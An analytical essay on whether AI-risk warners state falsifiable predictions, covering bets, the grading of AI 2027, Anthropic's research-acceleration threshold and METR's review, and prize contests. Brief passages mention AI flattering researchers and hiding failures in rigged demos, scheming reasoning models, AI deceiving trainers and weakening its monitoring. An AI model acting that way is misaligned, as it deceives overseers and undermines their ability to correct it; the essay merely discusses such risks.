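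Seeing AI progress faster than expected need not change someone's view of extinction risk. Caplan made the exam bet in January 2023 with Barnett, later a co-author of the Mechanize essay on unfalsifiable doom. That March, OpenAI's GPT-4 earned an A on one of Caplan's midterms, far sooner than he had expected. Yet in 2026 he was happy to make another bet against extinction. His surprise at the grade is consistent with that bet, because an AI that writes good economics answers need not have the goal of harming anyone. Barnett expects rapid progress and also doubts the case for doom.

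At the end of 2024, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet on whether AI could perform a set of tasks. The tasks range from understanding a new film to writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage has odds of ten to one, so he needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even on average, and his acceptance does not show that he thinks AI will probably succeed. A panel of judges will have to decide what counts as prize-worthy, which leaves more room for dispute than an exam grade does.

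The growth bet is worded much more precisely. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed on 15 and 16 August, specifies the exact government data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession cannot count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. But the bettors have yet to choose an arbiter, and nobody has put the money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay.

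The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but the break-even point is probably higher for the side taken by MacAskill, a philosopher. If the boom happens, most people will be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them. If a dollar is worth half as much to them after a boom as without one, the break-even probability is 33%. MacAskill avoids some of this problem because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks.

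Caplan has a similar bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether the next 20 years will bring something unprecedented in economic history. In Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to try to count "weird" production that official figures might miss, such as AIs building things in outer space for no human customer. This promise helps keep the bet about what AI can produce, but production on that scale outside human control might also be a sign of the danger Caplan dismisses. Neither growth bet has reached its deadline. If Moll or Caplan loses, an AI boom will have happened, but they will still have to decide whether it makes a catastrophe more likely.

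## Dated AI scenarios and company capability thresholds

Someone warning of a risk who finds nobody to bet with can still publish a dated series of predictions for others to check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents one as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027, according to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the company gets an AI that can do everything its best programmer does, faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows within the year. In one ending, AI with unintended goals destroys humanity, and in the other, people slow down and keep control.

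Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates, by which they gave even odds, were later. Kokotajlo's median for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, was 2028, while Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. Slower progress than in the AI 2027 scenario would therefore not necessarily show that any of them was wrong.

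### Grading the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts. It sets out a four-step method: write a detailed trajectory, wait, estimate how fast events are moving compared with the trajectory, and shift the remaining forecasts to match. A pace of 50% means progress is half as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
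|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall pace was about 65%, calculated by averaging within categories and then across them. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. That reason is sensible, and they published the other figures, but they could have chosen the method in April 2025, before they knew which one would make the scenario look most accurate.

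A mistake in the original graph of coding ability, which showed how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability, caused a similar problem. AI was progressing at 66% of the pace predicted by the published line, but at 104% of the pace the forecasting model should have produced. Both comparisons are informative, but a strict resolution rule would have judged the forecast by the published line.

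Research speed-up, which is central to the story, was far behind the prediction. The authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Their revised estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this measure scored only 17% mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level, not the rate of growth. The distinction is real, but the story still gave readers too early a date for when AI would transform research.

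By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the working figure (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Grading the same predictions at both dates would have shown how much of the rise came from faster progress and how much from easier predictions.

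Some of the misses were not about speed. In the story, China merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. A survey showed no increase. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests, perhaps rightly, that a different measure might have been better because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before, but the authors had picked the survey themselves.

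### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The table shows how two of the authors changed their median dates. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
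| February 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) opened by reminding readers that its authors had promised to update their timelines in both directions, and they had done so. Forecasters who only ever became more alarmed would deserve more suspicion.

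Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their timelines again in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that AI was improving about twice as fast at Anthropic as it had before. They calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months earlier than in the scenario. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, because it requires that the company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

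The four-step method did supply a rule for such changes. An event 20 months into the scenario should take about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 at 60%. For the automated coder, this gives mid-2027 or early 2028. But in August, Kokotajlo used the result only to move his forecast one month earlier. Most of the forecast came from a separate model, with adjustments by judgement. He and his colleagues tried to choose the model's inputs without looking at the dates they produced, although Lifland had already seen the results of a simpler version.

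For the November change, the August model was closer to a prior commitment. Because the published model gave a probability to every possible path, it already implied what the forecast should be if, for example, AI was speeding up research 1.7-fold by November. The authors kept only the paths that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for the superhuman researcher became February 2027. However, even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large, and they acknowledged that the model itself might therefore be wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

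In February they had named research speed-up as something to watch closely in 2026, alongside revenue, coding ability and other benchmarks. They had not said how much each should count, so nobody could have predicted that one evaluator's report would outweigh the rest.

They had also changed their forecasts to assume, since August, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier supplementary material had implied an allowance for political or other slowdowns, although some of them had already been forecasting without one. The new condition helps with the prevention paradox, because a treaty that halts AI research would not count as a failed forecast. But outsiders will need a way to tell whether progress was deliberately slowed or simply fell short of the forecast, and the forecasters have not given one.

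### Fast progress and dangerous progress

A reader might think there is a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the risk is 10%. If news like METR's raises the 40% to 90%, the risk rises to 22.5%. For a sceptic who also starts at 40% but sees only a 1% chance of catastrophe once research is automated, the same news raises the risk from 0.4% to 0.9%. Capability milestones can raise alarm a good deal, but they barely change estimates of how likely catastrophe is once research is automated, which is what most of the argument is about.

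*AI 2027* contained some predictions about behaviour. In the scenario, AI flatters researchers and hides evidence of failure in a few rigged demonstrations, but real use no longer produces incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its authors later acknowledged Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample. They left the question undecided because the prediction excluded cases in which users encouraged the AI, and this episode was partly prompted and partly spontaneous. If it counts, the scenario was wrong in an odd way for a warning, since it predicted better behaviour than the public saw. A prediction that could test the danger would specify how often AI should be expected to deceive its makers without encouragement if the scenario is right, and how often if it is wrong.

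### Looking for a disagreement with the sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expected AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. In July 2025 Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop where participants tried but failed to find something about the near term that they strongly disagreed on. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, lists what they agreed on.

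Both sides thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores and failed flight bookings would therefore not show which view was right. Both sides also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI behave as intended, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

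Narayanan and Kapoor named two findings that would count against them. Their view would have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade. They also wrote that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Few warners or sceptics have been so direct. But strong AGI would come too late to serve as an early sign, and they gave no measure of how much self-improvement would count. The joint statement promised better metrics for distinguishing the two futures but named none. A reader asked in the comments what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind.

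Lifland and Kokotajlo had joined sceptics in forecasting that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, by November 2026, they thought something very like it had a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. If the sceptics have kept to the shared forecast, the two camps now disagree and can compare results at the start of 2028.

In the joint statement, both sides also predicted that, before strong AGI, automating part of research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would accelerate "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic looks like evidence against this, though Asterisk gives no figure for what would count as dramatic. Faster research inside one company does not contradict two other claims by Narayanan and Kapoor. They expected a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to keep self-improving AI from becoming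 superintelligent. They also thought that a high benchmark score would not make the underlying job easy to automate, and that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies have made a different sort of commitment by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a company will treat a risk as present and act. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls these "conditional, or if-then, commitments." For example, if a model can give serious help with a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

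GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards and after a further assessment.

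An if-then rule lets people who disagree about the danger agree on what to do, because they only have to accept the condition and the response. The condition is a trigger for action, not a forecast, like the sea level at which a city starts building a barrier.

### The threshold for faster research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-driven acceleration of its own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it under the July 2026 policy. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. For the second, it must also be plausible that AI doing research, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial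 part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic compares progress with both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much and the pace it would expect without AI. Including the fastest pace can raise the threshold considerably. In a made-up example where capability usually rose by 10 points a year but once rose by 15 for a sustained period, the threshold would be 30 points a year rather than 20.

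Doubling the pace of AI progress also requires far more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, speeding up researchers fourfold only doubles the rate of discovery, so research labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Cotra raised this to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a twelvefold gain, although people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

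In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic wrote in the private report that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. "Less than two" was literally correct, but "about two" would have been more informative, because no method of measuring AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

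METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available then was low. These findings are consistent because the threshold is meant to give an early warning.

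In its wider assessment in November, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could check little of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern if the danger comes from rapid progress.

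Some people had written down numerical forecasts, which made their surprise measurable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised and criticised those who were, noting that a document released with an Anthropic model six weeks earlier gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

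### Meeting a threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced its conclusion in documents for a public share offering. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had shown.

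These statements do not conflict, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. There is also a good argument for acting on expectations. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research that caused it is months old, and Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had noticed a significant earlier acceleration only after it happened.

However, the announcement lacks most of what others would need to check it as a prediction. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when, and Zinner points out that METR could not publish the company's forecasts either. Without a date, no one can show that the company was wrong if the expected acceleration never arrives. A sealed forecast, lodged with METR and opened after a year, would protect the company's secrets and still let others check the prediction.

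The consequences so far are modest. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to monitor people and other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, invest in security research, and test its models' goals more systematically. In November it said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's first filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on AI improving AI. Meeting the threshold therefore signals both danger and the success of that plan, so the company has mixed motives in deciding when to declare the threshold met.

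### Thresholds reworded as models improve

Anthropic has repeatedly changed this threshold. Its October 2024 policy included a checkpoint at which AI could complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Some critics later wanted to make that checkpoint the threshold, because models were close to it. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, according to a passage from its changelog quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. One was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the other was a dramatic acceleration in progress. By July 2026 both of the routes Zinner describes were more demanding than automating entry-level work.

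The largest rewrite, version 3.0 in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. The company wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports the company's explanation that thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified its definition of the research threshold because readers had found the wording unclear, and said the change did not significantly alter the substance. Three more versions had followed by July.

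The explanation is believable. The 1.97 episode shows how hard it is to apply even a numerical threshold, and "dramatic acceleration" is much vaguer than a doubling. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, likewise describes the new definitions as more detailed than the old ones, under a heading that calls the rules "serious but not literal". But a company that clarifies a rule as its models approach it already knows roughly which wording they would meet. Medical researchers face the same suspicion when they refine an outcome after collecting the data. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked. To show that a change was only a clarification, it could also assess its current models under both the old and new wording.

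### What would lower the concern

The May 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to keep its lighter safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under the July 2026 definition, a doubling would not count if extra staff or computing power explained it. Both provisions describe findings that would mean the company did not have to act, but neither describes a finding that would lead it to consider automated research less dangerous, such as several generations of models that sped up research without ever trying to weaken their monitoring.

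A stand-down rule would be easier to write. For example, Anthropic could say that it will withdraw its November announcement if an outside evaluator finds progress below 1.5 times the baseline in two consecutive yearly reviews. Whatever the reason for the slowdown, the company could then relax precautions that depend on the speed of progress. It would still need separate evidence about its models' behaviour before relaxing its other precautions.

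## How often warners say what would change their minds

Anthropic's policy is a single example, so it does not show how often warners in general name a finding that would reassure them. The closest counts are of other features of predictions, such as whether they gave a date, admitted any uncertainty or came true.

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the 79 included no mention of uncertainty, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that included uncertainty had fewer search results, so people were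 more likely to come across the confident ones.

All 48 forecasts failed, but Rode pointed out that people can only ever observe a truly apocalyptic forecast failing. If 48 people had each given the world a 1% chance of ending, all their dates would probably have passed without an apocalypse too. The failures are a problem mainly for forecasters who were nearly certain, such as Paul Ehrlich, who described some of his predictions of environmental collapse as near certainties.

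Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts kept placing the apocalypse about 20 years away. The average was 22 years in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years in the 68 made later. But at least 37 of the later forecasts must have expired by 2020, so that group probably includes many much shorter deadlines and some very long ones.

A date makes a warning checkable only if it is attached to an event people can observe. The then Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and when a deadline expired he repeated the warning with a new one. Rode counts him among those who have been wrong so far. A defender could reply that an ecosystem may be beyond saving years before it visibly collapses, but if so, the deadline was never a test of the warning. Setting a date also doesn't commit anyone to worrying less once it passes. Prince Charles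 set several dates but did not say how much his concern would fall if they passed without a collapse.

Warners who admit uncertainty still haven't said what would change their minds. "Between 2030 and 2050" is often more honest than "2030", but it also gives the warner 20 more years before anyone can object. Rode and Fischbeck recommend making smaller predictions about nearer events, so that people can learn how accurate a forecaster is before deciding whether to believe the large ones.

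### Sixty-nine graded forecasts about AI

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, roughly follows that advice. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Each prediction must include a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The wording is never edited afterwards, and every verdict is published with a reason.

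They graded their own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Counting partial hits this way makes the most difference for the 2025 predictions, where it raises the rate from 20% to 45%, because there were two hits, five partial hits and three misses. They warn readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

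The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is a good result. The authors point out that most of the events were unlikely. They did better than they expected if they privately gave each event a 30% chance, but much worse if they gave each one 80%.

In 2023 they predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It didn't happen in time, and they recorded a miss even though it happened later. That was strict, since being wrong only about timing is one of the most common excuses Tetlock heard from his experts. But setting a deadline did not make clear what a miss would mean. One reader could have taken it as evidence that AI was progressing more slowly than the forecasters believed, and another as an error of a few months.

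The same gap appears when a forecast turns out to be too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, graded his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd concluded that he had been too slow and explained two mistakes in how he had extended the trends. A surprise that large should change someone's wider view of AI, but no one can tell how much from a forecast of a test score alone.

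Political predictions have done worse than technical ones. The State of AI Report scored its own forecasts up to 2024 at 63% for research and 38% for geopolitics, although only four were about geopolitics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. His technical forecasts mostly held up, but he wrongly expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI goes, and that forecasts are already becoming less precise. If so, early signs will be hardest to specify for the parts of a warning that depend on governments.

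### Ten prominent warnings about AI

The table below shows whether ten well-known AI warnings included an early sign, a date, a probability and a disconfirming finding. The warnings are four joint statements, three long essays and three personal warnings from September 2026. The table covers only the central passage of each, the few sentences that most people read or saw quoted, so the essays may offer more elsewhere. The sample is only illustrative, and the three personal warnings came within days of each other in response to the same event.

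In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's joint statement *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a joint statement from the same year, is a single sentence that names the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, more than 50,000 people called for a ban on superintelligence in a text reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which, as Willison quotes it, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*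 notes that the signatories did not ask for a pause.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the earliest of the essays, *Situational Awareness*, in 2024. The others are *The Problem*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026).

The personal warnings came after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Paul Christiano's warning appears in Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

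| Warning | Early sign | Date | Probability | Finding that would reassure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | None | None for the harm | None | Justified confidence that the effects will be good |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | None | None | None |
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | AI overtakes college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | AGI by 2027 | "Strikingly plausible" | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None | None | None | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe |
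| MIRI | None | None | Above 90% without an aggressive policy response | None |
| Amodei, 2026 | None | None | Declines to give one | AI advances much more slowly than he imagines |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| Coxon, 2026 | None | End of the decade | "Could" | None |
| Hubinger, 2026 | None | Within a decade | Above 10% | None |
| Christiano, 2026 | None | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" | None |

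Hubinger is the only one who gives both a date and a number, but waiting ten years would hardly test his estimate. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade if the risk is 10%, and a 99% chance if it is 1%. A reader who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, if humanity survived, lower the probability they give Hubinger's 10% figure only from 50% to 48%.

MIRI's estimate is much bolder. If a reader initially thought a 90% risk and the same 1% alternative equally likely, survival would cut their credence in the 90% risk to about 9%. But the passage sets no deadline, and the estimate applies only if governments do not respond aggressively.

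Three of the ten describe something that would lower the concern or lift the demand, but none gives a way to measure it. The most definite condition is the scientific consensus in the 2025 statement. It resembles the agreed solution that would have cut the concerned forecasters' median estimate to 2%. Someone would still have to decide which scientists count and how many must agree. The statement's other condition, strong public support, has no bearing on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Amodei could have turned his remark about slower progress into a criterion by naming a pace and a year.

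Christiano's entry is surprising because in 2022, while negotiating a bet, he had told Yudkowsky exactly how far a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad would move two of his probabilities. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies also committed themselves because researchers asked them to. These cases suggest that many warners can give numbers if asked, and that counting public statements understates what they would be willing to write down.

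### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay people who changed its mind about AI. It expected to use its beliefs to decide how to grant hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, published his own probabilities as the fund's position and listed the changes to them that would earn a prize.

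| Claim | Probability in 2022 | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it past |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No larger prize |

The smaller prizes did not require very strong evidence. Lowering the fund's probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the catastrophe is not coming as if it is, and raising it to 35% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3 in the other direction. The larger prizes required stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 6 to reach 3% and 17 to reach 75%. A critic of the warning could therefore win a prize of either size with weaker evidence than someone who wanted to raise the fund's estimate.

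Few warners have offered so much money to have their minds changed, but the fund did not name an observation that would change its own. Asked what could substantially alter its views, Beckstead answered, "We don't know." He hinted that he would probably change his views if someone convinced him that the premises in Joe Carlsmith's argument for AI risk deserved much higher or lower probabilities. A group of technical experts could also persuade him if they reached very different conclusions and explained the errors in the existing arguments.

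The fund would judge the entries itself, and its decisions were final. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the problem would admit a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries. If the panel thought an unsuccessful entry deserved a large prize, the fund would pay its author at least $200,000. This was a good safeguard, though the payment was smaller than the missed prize.

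FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether the fund would have kept its promise. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 adversarial collaboration, soon announced a replacement for the Future Fund's contest, calling it the "spiritual successor" (Open Philanthropy 2023). The new contest offered $225,000 across six prizes and dropped the thresholds. An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff would judge essays mainly on whether they raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs. The panelists' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A single threshold would have made little sense for judges who disagreed that much, but the organisation could have recorded each judge's estimate before and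 after reading.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries, several of whom argued against the case for alarm. One put the chance that AI would deceive its trainers by default below 1%. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its existential risk tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. These awards show that it is willing to hear critics, but Schukraft does not report how far any judge's probabilities moved, and he notes that the judges rewarded some arguments whose conclusions they rejected.

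### Individuals who tried it

Without a prize or a bet to prompt them, some people have published criteria for changing their minds. *Worlds where I wouldn't worry about AI risk* is one attempt, and some of its signals concern whether the writer's own work is useful, such as finding it hard to get a job in a field that everyone calls neglected. That might be a good reason to change careers, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

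A participant in an online discussion proposed a much more specific test. If AI became able to write "non-trivial" scientific papers in physics and mathematics, and humanity was still alive six months later, their estimate of the probability of doom would drop below 1%. The test specifies an observation, a time limit and a new probability, and none of the ten warnings included all three. Another participant objected that six months of survival rules out only the fastest routes to disaster. Someone who started at 50% could justify dropping to 1% only if they thought humanity was about a hundred times less likely to survive those six months if the danger was real than if it wasn't. The test also needs a rule for deciding when its condition has been met. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, so the six months may already have begun, but people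 could disagree about the physics papers and about what counts as non-trivial.

People more often explain a change of mind afterwards than say in advance what would cause it. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a researcher explains becoming less worried that AI models that write out their reasoning before answering will scheme, meaning perform well in training in order to protect long-term goals. In 2022 the researcher might have given such models a non-negligible chance of scheming, yet the models' written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of it. This is the right kind of evidence to respond to, but the 2022 expectation is a reconstruction, and Tetlock found that experts often misremember their earlier forecasts in their own favour.

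Published estimates can also change for reasons that no criterion stated in advance would cover. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives a higher probability of an AI catastrophe than its author had estimated a year before. A modest part of the rise came from new evidence, but most of it came from dropping an adjustment that had cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten. Correcting a bad method is sensible, but readers who saw only the two totals would think that events had been far more alarming than the author believed.

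## Why warners avoid saying what would prove them wrong

Many forecasters give numbers when researchers ask for them, so more warners could presumably publish what would prove them wrong. But doing so exposes them to losses they can avoid by staying silent.

In the example used earlier to explain Bayes' rule, a warner has 20% credence in a danger and names a sign with an 80% chance of appearing if the warning is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. A warner who promises to withdraw the warning if the sign fails to appear has a 60% chance of having to do so publicly. In most of those cases the warning will have been wrong anyway, but there is a 4% chance overall that the warner will withdraw a correct warning.

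In return, people may take the warning more seriously if the sign does appear. There is a 16% chance that the danger is real and the sign appears, and a 4% chance that the danger is real and it doesn't. Suppose people have a 30% chance of acting in time on a warning without a criterion, and no chance once the warner has withdrawn it. The promise then makes timely action on a real danger more likely overall only if it raises the chance of action after the sign appears from 30% to more than 37.5%. If the sign precedes only half of real dangers, that chance has to rise above 60%.

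An extinction is equally bad in the 4% of cases where a warner would stand down before it and the 16% where the promise could help, so its size is no reason to avoid the promise, though a warner might feel that even a 4% chance is intolerable. But the warner bears the embarrassment of a retreat, while the public gets most of the benefit from a more credible warning.

### Whether false alarms cost trust

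How much withdrawing a warning would hurt the warner depends on how people treat warners who have been wrong. Much of the evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about 75% of which are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. However, they had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings.

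Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to respond. In their model, a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. Yet residents' impressions of the false alarm rate did not match the real one, and over 60% thought there were few or no false alarms. It is unclear how a rate that people hadn't noticed could have changed their behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

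A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, roughly 30% of whom lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, but people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

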